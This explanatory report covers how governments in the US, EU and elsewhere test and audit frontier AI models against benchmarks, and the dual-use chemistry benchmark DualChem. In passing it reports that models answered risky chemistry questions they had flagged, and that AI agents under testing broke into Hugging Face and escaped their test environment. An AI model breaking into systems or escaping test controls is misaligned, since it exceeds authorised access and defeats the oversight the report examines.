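# Government audits of AI models against benchmarks, and whether independent verification can keep pace with development

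## What it means for a government to audit an AI model against a benchmark

In a government audit of an AI model, a public body or its contractor tests the model and judges whether it meets a stated standard. The audits of most interest concern frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can be as simple as a few hundred exam questions with an answer key, or as complex as a simulated computer network that the model has to break into.

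One reason for governments to test AI models is that a model that helps a chemist make a drug may also help somebody make a poison. Another is that the companies that build the models have mostly tested them by their own standards. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Outside checks now exist in several countries, but developers replace their leading models within months, so a check that takes a year to arrange may well describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

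### Evaluation, audit and independent verification

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. One result might be that the model answered two thirds of the questions correctly. An audit checks a model, or its developer's claims and practices, against a stated standard and ends in a verdict, such as "this model stays below the level at which the law requires extra security". Audits normally include evaluations, but an evaluation without a stated standard is not an audit, however good the measurement, because nobody has decided what score would be too high.

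Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) draw much the same distinctions in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They use "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing it used in training. They reserve "frontier AI auditing" for outside work that combines verification with evaluation and rests on "deep, secure access to non-public information". This definition is demanding, since most outside assessments today, they write, rely on public information and on products that anybody can use.

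Independent verification is an audit or evaluation by a body that the developer does not choose, pay, direct or silence. Real arrangements meet these conditions only in part.

The developer, a contractor it hires, or a public body can test an AI model. The developer knows the model best and has full access to it, but also has a commercial interest in releasing it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, says a contractor can confirm the developer's safety claims, add a method independent of the developer's own, and supply expertise the developer lacks. Supporters of outside checks disagree about how much of the testing public bodies should do. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone can supply the expertise, capacity and agility needed. Scale AI, which sells private testing, argued in February 2025 that an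 in-house government operation would be costly, slow to build and unlikely to meet demand.

The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first public bodies for testing AI in 2023, both called the AI Safety Institute. The British body is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Jake Taylor, who helped start the American effort and now runs an AI company, recalls in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that a consortium of more than 200 organisations formed at the launch and spread useful norms on topics such as biodefence and child safety, while the small evaluation team had "neither the funding nor the access" to work alongside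 the laboratories. In November 2024 the institutes of several countries formed a network. Scale AI soon afterwards counted ten member nations, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and Canada. The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, issues guidance on how to run evaluations.

### The steps of an audit, and how far DualChem goes

An audit against a benchmark follows a fairly fixed order. The auditor chooses a property, builds or picks tasks, obtains access to the model, gets the model to show what it can do, scores the answers, compares the score with a threshold, and delivers a verdict that somebody acts on. A recent example is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI released in autumn 2026 as the first from its partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it in some detail.

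Choosing which property to measure is difficult. NIST concedes that many evaluations of AI systems do not state precisely what they measured. For DualChem, Scale AI asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government picked chemistry. Madhu Sehwag, the company's research lead, described two aims. The first was to see how models handle dual-use questions, whose answers can be used for good or harm. The second was to see how much "uplift" a novice gets, meaning help beyond what the person already knows. A set of questions suits the first aim much better than the second, because observing uplift directly would require giving novices the same task with and without the model and comparing how they did. The DualChem results that FedScoop reports are models' scores on questions, so any conclusion about novices requires a further inference.

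The French evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators who are short of time, computing or staff to settle decision-relevance first, according to a summary by UK AISI. This means identifying which decision the result will inform before committing resources to the evaluation.

The next step is choosing the tasks. CAISI's draft guidance on this step, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (open to public comment until 31 March 2026), has evaluators define their objectives before selecting benchmarks to fit them. DualChem's builders wrote new tasks because existing benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, and they wanted realistic questions with an ambiguous purpose. Experts curated the set of 600 questions, which covers subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, and doctoral-level evaluators reviewed it. Sehwag's example is a question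 about how to synthesise a protein, where the same process can yield a good material or a bad one.

Scale AI keeps the questions from developers, which makes DualChem a held-out test. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, gave the usual reason, which is that models "overfit" to tests that circulate widely, so a high score may reflect practice on those questions. NIST has a second programme that also keeps its test data secret, called AI Technology Evaluation. As NIST describes it, data owners submit original datasets that nobody else can access, developers submit models, and NIST measures the models on the data. Secrecy addresses only one of the ways a benchmark can mislead, and it does not correct wrong answer keys, for instance.

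Auditors can have two main kinds of access. With query access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does. Inside access adds the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its internal states, its training records or the developer's staff. Query access is enough for a question set like DualChem, which Scale AI ran on roughly 30 frontier models. Testing a model before release is called pre-deployment evaluation, and at that stage even query access requires the developer's agreement or a legal power. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who share non-public material typically do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

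Once auditors have access, they must get the model to perform as well as it can, which is called elicitation. Much of this work involves the harness, the software around the model that sets its tools, memory, number of attempts and budget. A model that gets one try at a synthesis problem and no reference works may fail, while the same model succeeds with ten tries and a database. Developers also add safeguards against harmful use, including refusal training, filters and monitoring. A low score can therefore mean either that the model lacks the capability or that its safeguards blocked the answer, and the auditor must decide whether to test with the safeguards on or off. The NAAIMES (2026) guidance does not cover adversarial testing of safeguards. It also excludes evaluations of agents (models that use tools over long tasks), where the design of the harness and the sealed-off test environment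 needs separate treatment.

Models typically scored about 50 percent accuracy on DualChem, and the best scored about 67 percent. Sehwag was surprised that models that recognised a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases. Her team had expected refusals to be common when the risk was high and the benefit low, and rare in the opposite case, but found no such relation. The models' ratings of a question's severity also varied a good deal compared with the experts' ratings. An average score would have hidden all this. It can also hide unreliability, because a model that gets the same two thirds of the questions right every time poses a different problem from one that gets different questions right from run to run. A Princeton group stressed unreliability in its comment on the NIST draft, arguing that accuracy is necessary but that evaluators should not aim at accuracy alone.

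A DualChem score of 67 percent does not by itself show whether a model did well enough to cause concern. An evaluation becomes an audit when somebody sets a threshold, which is the score or finding at which a rule attaches a consequence to a model. Setting one requires connecting scores to harm, for instance by showing that above a certain level an untrained person could complete a synthesis they could not otherwise manage. FedScoop reports no threshold for DualChem, and Fenkell said that the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. The NAAIMES guidance also puts the interpretation of results outside its scope. In another field, the US government has begun to define a threshold through the classified benchmark of hacking ability in Executive Order 14409.

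A worrying chemistry result also has no set consequence. A government could demand stronger safeguards, ask for a delay, refuse to buy the model, or warn the agencies and companies most exposed. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) leans towards warning, with officials interpreting the findings and passing them on so that defenders can prepare before wide release. So far, nothing ties any of these responses to a DualChem score. DualChem is a fairly careful evaluation that a government could build an audit on.

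### Four questions about independence

Whether an auditor is independent depends on at least four facts, though people tend to treat it as one. In the same audit, an auditor can be independent in some of these respects and not in others.

A developer that chooses its own auditor can shop around for a lenient one. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors. Under the February 2025 agreement, the American institute chose the evaluator. FedScoop reported at the time that Scale AI was the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf. Each developer still decided whether to submit its models for assessment.

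Philanthropy has covered part of the cost of outside assessments, but a proposal in Tech Policy Press calls that money unpredictable and insufficient, and would have frontier companies pay into a common fund. With a common fund, no single company could reward an auditor for a favorable assessment, but the industry as a whole would still be the customer. Taylor rejects a related plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body financed by frontier laboratories, because it "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". Public money avoids that problem but does not remove every conflict of interest, because governments hire contractors that have other clients. Scale AI, for example, says it works for leading model builders as well as for governments.

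A public institute whose appointments and budget are independent of the industry can still have nothing to test if the developer refuses access. Scale AI complains that developers control what gets tested, how it is tested, and what gets published. Scale AI sells evaluations, so it has an interest in saying this, but Brundage and colleagues, a group of several dozen people from universities, non-profits and companies, similarly say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

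Under the 2025 agreement, developers could test with Scale AI and then choose whether to share the results, even with the American institute, so they could keep a bad result to themselves. Governments also withhold information, often for good reasons. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* makes maximum transparency the default, but the institute accepts that evaluators should withhold sensitive material such as datasets on chemical and biological hazards. Outside readers cannot tell whether a result was withheld for security or to avoid embarrassment.

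### What "keeping pace" means

Taylor describes a widening "verification asymmetry" in which rapidly growing AI capabilities outpace the capacity to check them. Whether he is right depends on what counts as keeping up, and a testing programme can succeed or fail at that in four separate ways.

Coverage is whether the relevant models get tested at all. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, when NIST announced its latest agreements with developers. Testing before release depends on the developers' consent. Scale AI points out that Chinese laboratories will not volunteer such access to the United States, so American testers can evaluate a new DeepSeek model only after its release.

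A result is timely if it arrives before the decision it should inform. Taylor compares two ways of checking silicon wafers in a chip factory. A test at the end of the line shows only that a wafer has failed, while measurements at each stage show which stage went wrong, early enough to act. He thinks AI evaluation still happens largely at the end of the line, in a process that ships a product every six months. Results can also become outdated after delivery because developers constantly adjust models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

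A benchmark's headroom is how much further improvement it can measure. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in biology benchmarks were no longer informative, but that a group of hard tasks still separated the models and accounted for most of the recent gains. DualChem has headroom for now, since its best models score about 67 percent. But building a benchmark with headroom takes time. Scale AI and the American institute announced their partnership in February 2025, and their first benchmark appeared more than a year and a half later, in autumn 2026. That time may not all have gone into writing questions, but at Taylor's rate of one release every six months, developers would have released about three generations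 of models before the benchmark appeared.

Effect is whether the audit's result changes anything. In the clearest example of success, which Brundage and colleagues describe, UK AISI and CAISI found safety problems in models before release, and the developers fixed them. No threshold required the fixes, and because the arrangement was voluntary, the developers could have released the models unchanged.

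## Testing powers and agreements in the United States

Federal testing of AI models in the United States depends on the developers' consent. An executive order established one programme, which gives an intelligence agency the leading role. Another is based on agreements between CAISI and five developers. Six companies have also promised the White House to hire their own auditors. Members of Congress have proposed compulsory audits, but no such bill had become law by the end of November 2026.

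### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of the order deals with defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks, but Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a testing scheme. The Department of War acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service. The departments need only consult NIST, the parent body of CAISI.

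Clause (a) requires the departments to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The clause covers only hacking ability, so a model that gave excellent advice on chemical synthesis but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it, whatever its score on DualChem.

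The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. On a strict reading, that phrase refers to the threshold, and clause (b) names only "the Federal Government" as deciding whether a particular model qualifies. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, interprets the order as giving the director the final say on individual models too, which is probably how the scheme works. The departments share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own model's score.

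When a model crosses the threshold and becomes a covered model, its developer may give the government early access to it. The order sets no score that a model must stay below, and it does not prescribe what should happen if testers find something alarming. Designation is a way to screen for models that warrant a closer look, and does not yet amount to an audit verdict.

Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. They can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the models early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

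The order allows government access to a model up to 30 days before the developer releases it to partners, but many reports wrongly count the 30 days back from public release. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, described access "up to 30 days before releasing them". The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), correctly refers to partners in its summary but later describes time to probe models "before public release". If a developer planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the order would allow government access from 1 September. Under the misreading, access would begin on 2 October, when partners already had the model.

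The order does not fix how long the partner stage lasts, so the gap between government access and public release could also be much shorter than two months. Thirty days is the maximum period of access, so a developer that offers three days is still within the terms. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* notes that the administration had earlier considered 90 days.

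Under clause (c), section 3 cannot be read as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models. The clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, including export control, which the government used that summer to make Anthropic suspend access to its most advanced models. Section 5 also creates no rights enforceable in court and makes the order subject to existing appropriations.

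A developer can therefore formally ignore the scheme. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways coverage could fail: major developers decline to take part, the criteria turn out too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Lawyers and policy analysts doubt that the largest companies can realistically refuse. According to the Mondaq note, participation will probably be close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks the laboratories have probably calculated that they would lose more by resisting than by complying.

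The government has asked for more than the order mentions. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency's deputy director would not name the participating companies. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of a Politico report, states that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the British testers before release. Companies therefore seem to have some room to refuse such a request, or at least to get permission to share a model earlier.

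### The framework and the lawsuit over it

Officials finished the framework on time. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with a larger group of companies. The same day, Forlini reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that only companies that might take part would learn the details. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the companies at the meeting, including Meta and Nvidia, accepted this arrangement. The public and much of the industry still did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were, or who the trusted partners were. Smaller laboratories were unhappy about this.

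In September, sources told Axios that basic questions remained open, including who reviews the models and how to define a covered frontier model. According to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), one source described the definition as the government telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. If that is accurate, either the NSA had not yet settled the threshold or developers had not learned what it was. In either case, a developer would have to guess whether it should come forward.

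Companies were using the process anyway. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early September that his company had submitted Astra for review, and he called the process "productive". Outsiders know little beyond that remark, because neither the government nor developers have to publish results or confirm that a review took place.

Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September in federal court in Washington. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group agrees that governments should test frontier models rigorously. It objects that the executive branch is choosing which products can be released, and which customers get them first, without legislation or oversight from Congress. The complaint describes a "secret de facto regulatory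 regime", as quoted in *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* (Berg, 2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology, another non-profit, wrote separately to the White House to urge it to publish the framework.

In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but the government released no records, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government replied in a letter of 30 October, with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny, a small news site that reviewed both documents, describes them in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and claimed that the law exempts every page from release. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another is a seven-page draft of the executive order from May,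 which the government offered as the record on legal authority.

The other 28 records are messages to AI laboratories naming the trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access. The earliest dates from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. So the government was deciding who could have a covered model before it had finished the rules for doing so, which fits De Mooy's description of an informal process that ran through the summer. The government says it withheld these messages because the partner lists derive from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. If so, early access would go mostly to organisations that were already customers of the laboratories.

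For the framework, the government relies on national security, a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of presidential and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

### Should the benchmark be secret?

There are two good reasons to keep the test items secret. Developers cannot train on a held-out test, and a hostile state could use published hacking tasks to learn where American defences are weak. Hickok, who criticises the testing scheme for its secrecy and for the NSA's role in it, accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect.

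Both reasons support keeping the tasks and methods secret, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the number of models reviewed, how long a review took, or whether it ended in a restriction. De Mooy argues that classification should protect technical findings, "not the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself". She wants the government to publish yearly figures on all three.

The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider able to catch a mistake. Outside researchers often find faults in public benchmarks, but far fewer people can examine a classified one. If the NSA's tasks were too easy to separate a dangerous model from a harmless one, or if its test harness kept models from showing their full abilities, the error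 could persist for a long time.

Hickok adds that the order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, and does not require an unclassified summary for Congress. Smaller companies and academics cannot tell whether the agency applies its threshold consistently. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish their criteria and courts can later examine the records.

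To remedy this, the Federation proposes bringing in security-cleared assessors from federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These non-profit centres work under long-term government contracts that restrict outside work, so AI developers do not fund them. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

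The proposal solves the problem of industry money. It does less to make assessors independent of the government, because the centres hold contracts with the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. An assessor might hesitate to criticise its largest customer's benchmark. Still, a second technical team with access to the classified tasks would make errors more likely to be found. The Federation concedes that the extra step takes time and resources, and with a window of at most 30 days, time could be harder to find than resources.

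De Mooy proposes a compromise modeled on export control, in which the government would publish either a list of the capabilities that trigger review or a screen based on computing power, and keep the detailed tests secret. For decades, the US government has published the thresholds that bring a product under export control, such as encryption key length or processor performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could therefore read a rule and know whether it applied to them.

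The analogy holds only in part. Engineers choose the length of an encryption key, so they know it before they build the product, but developers have to test a model to discover its hacking ability, and the result depends on the harness. A published rule such as "models that can break into a defended network without help" would identify the kind of ability that matters, but two competent teams could disagree about whether a given model has it.

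The amount of computing used in training is more like a key length, because a developer can know it in advance and an official can check it. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft bill in Congress, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25. De Mooy acknowledges that developers can plan training to stay below a threshold, that more efficient algorithms get more capability out of the same computing, and that cheap further training can add abilities after the main run. She therefore treats computing as a way to screen for developers who must come forward, to be combined with tests of dangerous capabilities.

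Used like that, the middle way would answer the developers' complaint that they cannot tell whether the scheme covers them. It would also let outsiders notice when a model that clearly met the public criterion had skipped review. To check whether the NSA scored a model correctly, someone outside the agency would still need access to the classified part. De Mooy's idea and the Federation's therefore complement each other well.

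Her other demands do not depend on the benchmark. A review should have a fixed end, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its grounds. A developer should receive written reasons and be able to appeal to another authority. The government should also publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, a status that roughly 100 organisations held when she wrote. The Federation wants NIST to write those criteria.

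### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI's agreements predate the order and cover a broader range of subjects. The American institute signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. Shortly before the order, the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the first two to match the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements allow evaluations before public release, assessments afterwards, and joint research.

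The period here does run until public release, unlike the order's, which may have contributed to the confusion in the press. A single model can therefore go through two federal reviews with different testers and end points, one by CAISI under its agreement and one under the order.

The agreements set no threshold and no penalty. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 versions did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. Coverage has improved, with five developers now included, but Meta is not among them. Publication has become less likely because the administration reportedly told CAISI, days after the order, to stop issuing public reports of its assessments.

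CAISI also has no statute of its own, so an administration can reshape or close it. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise money for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if the bill passed, the centre would presumably still need developers' agreement to evaluate their models.

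### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the president and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and to make sure the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, and so does an independent external auditor. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what the auditors find.

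The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set one. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance. CNA's account gives no date for a finished audit.

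The auditor is due a month before the minimum standards, so it may have little to audit against in the first weeks. The standards are also the companies' own. An auditor who checks whether controls are "operating as intended" relies on the company to define what was intended, so a company with undemanding controls could pass. Each company hires its auditor, and the reports that Arnold & Porter describes go to the company's own board. Judged by who chooses the auditor, pays it and controls publication, this is a weak form of independence, although it brings outsiders closer to the training process than the order does.

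Breaking the accord has no direct penalty, but Arnold & Porter see some indirect ones. A company that publicly promises an audit and then skips it could face a claim for deceptive practices or, if it is publicly traded, a Securities and Exchange Commission action for misleading investors. Customers could write the accord's commitments into contracts, and courts might come to treat those commitments as the ordinary standard of care. The accord's text suggests that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense.

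### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). That draft combined transparency duties, independent audits and security testing with a three-year block on state rules.

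As introduced, the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would have two levels of audit. A developer counts as "large" if it has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A large developer would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party every year to check that it follows the plan. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other.

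The second level is for "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. While the annual audit checks whether a developer follows its own plan, the IVO would judge whether the plan is good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill names no benchmarks. Each IVO would propose its own when it applied for a licence, and could lose the licence if technology made its methods obsolete.

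An IVO would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a bad report. Developers would have to give the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and it would also cover models that a company uses only internally. The access rules alone go well beyond anything in the order or the accord.

The first reports might not arrive until about two years after enactment. The Commerce Department would have to write the licensing rules within 180 days of enactment, and a very large developer would have up to a year after the first suitable IVO got its licence to retain one. Even if that licence came on the day the rules were due, the developer's deadline would fall about 18 months after enactment, and the first report could follow six months later.

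The bill also lets officials raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, a weakness that matters more as time passes. If better algorithms produce dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the erosion De Mooy warns about, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The original text of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would instead set a federal minimum and leave more protective state laws in place. She had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the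 Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The change matters for state laws on frontier AI and its auditors, including California's SB 813 and AB 1405, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. Under a federal floor, whether each law stands would depend on how its duties compare with the final federal ones, and states could still demand more from auditors than federal law requires. Axios reported that existing state laws do not cover the July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

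Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes. Her new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting his own testing and audit bill, also with a federal floor.

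## Testing powers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union can already compel access to AI models, a power that members of Congress have only proposed. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to order a developer to open a general-purpose AI model for testing, and to fine it for refusing. By early December the Commission had sent developers many questions but had not publicly reported any tests under this power. The United Kingdom has experienced testers, but they have no legal right to access models. China requires developers to pass numerically scored tests before launch, though the questions mostly concern forbidden content.

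### The European procedure in order

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on developers, which it calls providers, of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do large-scale harm across the Union. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Providers have had these duties since August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

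The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, prefers to begin informally. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues with developers the "first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases where dialogue is not enough.

The first formal step is a request for information under Article 91. The Commission can ask for the documents a provider must keep and anything else it needs to check compliance, and it must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline. The AI Office may also open a "structured dialogue" before requesting information or access to a model. Under *Article 92*, which governs evaluations, the dialogue before access covers the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. The dialogue is optional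 for the AI Office, so a provider cannot insist on one to gain time.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office can do this to check compliance when the answers to a request for information under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. Only the first ground depends on such a request, so in an urgent case the Office could test a model for systemic risk without requesting information first.

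Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order risk reduction only where an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. A provider's written answers alone are therefore not enough for the Commission to order that measure. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

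Fines come under Article 101. The maximum is the higher of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) summarises it. A provider with €20 billion in turnover would risk up to €600 million. Refusing access to a model is a ground for a fine in its own right, separate from any failing in the model. (Press reports that mention 7 percent are quoting the ceiling for other breaches of the Act, such as prohibited practices.)

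The Act names no benchmark and no score at which the Commission must intervene. An EU evaluation would therefore be an audit against a standard expressed in words, and two competent evaluators could interpret the same result differently. However, the Commission can change its tests as models improve without new legislation.

### What the Commission can demand, and what protects the provider

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (the connections that customers' software uses) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission may ask for:

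- query access through an interface, or the internal access that staff use
- the source code and the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while the model is running

The list is open-ended. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees have, and the provider may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also specify minimum speed and throughput. An evaluator testing an agent over a slow connection may run out of time before a long task is finished and so underestimate the model.

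The Commission may also require the provider to turn off logging of the evaluator's activity. Logging normally leaves a copy of secret test questions on the provider's servers, where they could end up in training data. Turning it off can keep the questions secret, and makes it harder for the provider to work out which risk the Commission is worried about.

On paper, these are the strongest access rights described so far. They are much stronger than the voluntary access in Executive Order 14409 and at least as strong as the rights in the proposed FRONTIER Act.

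The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It normally chooses them through an open call, which it can use to build a standing list for later appointments without a new competition. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and maintain adequate security.

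These factors must be weighed but do not automatically disqualify an evaluator. That is probably unavoidable, because many of the people who can test a frontier model have recently worked for a company that makes one. A firm like Scale AI, which has model builders among its clients, would have to explain those ties but could still be appointed. The European arrangement does much better on who chooses the evaluator and who controls access than the White House accord, under which each company hires its own auditor. It does less for publication, since the implementing regulation contains no duty to publish an evaluation's results.

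The provider has several protections. A request for access must give reasons and a deadline, and the provider can ask for more time. The provider can also object to an expert, and the Commission can dismiss the expert if the provider clearly proves a lack of independence or competence. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The provider can see the file, though only outside lawyers and experts bound by confidentiality may read the unredacted version. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and investigative steps it takes restart that period.

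These protections do not in themselves make an evaluation slow, because most of them apply to fines, not testing. In an emergency, the regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, and the Commission must find that, at first sight, the provider has broken the Act.

That last condition could be hard to meet before release. In a legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. On that reading, many of the duties begin only with release. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official partly agreed, saying that the Commission will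 not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

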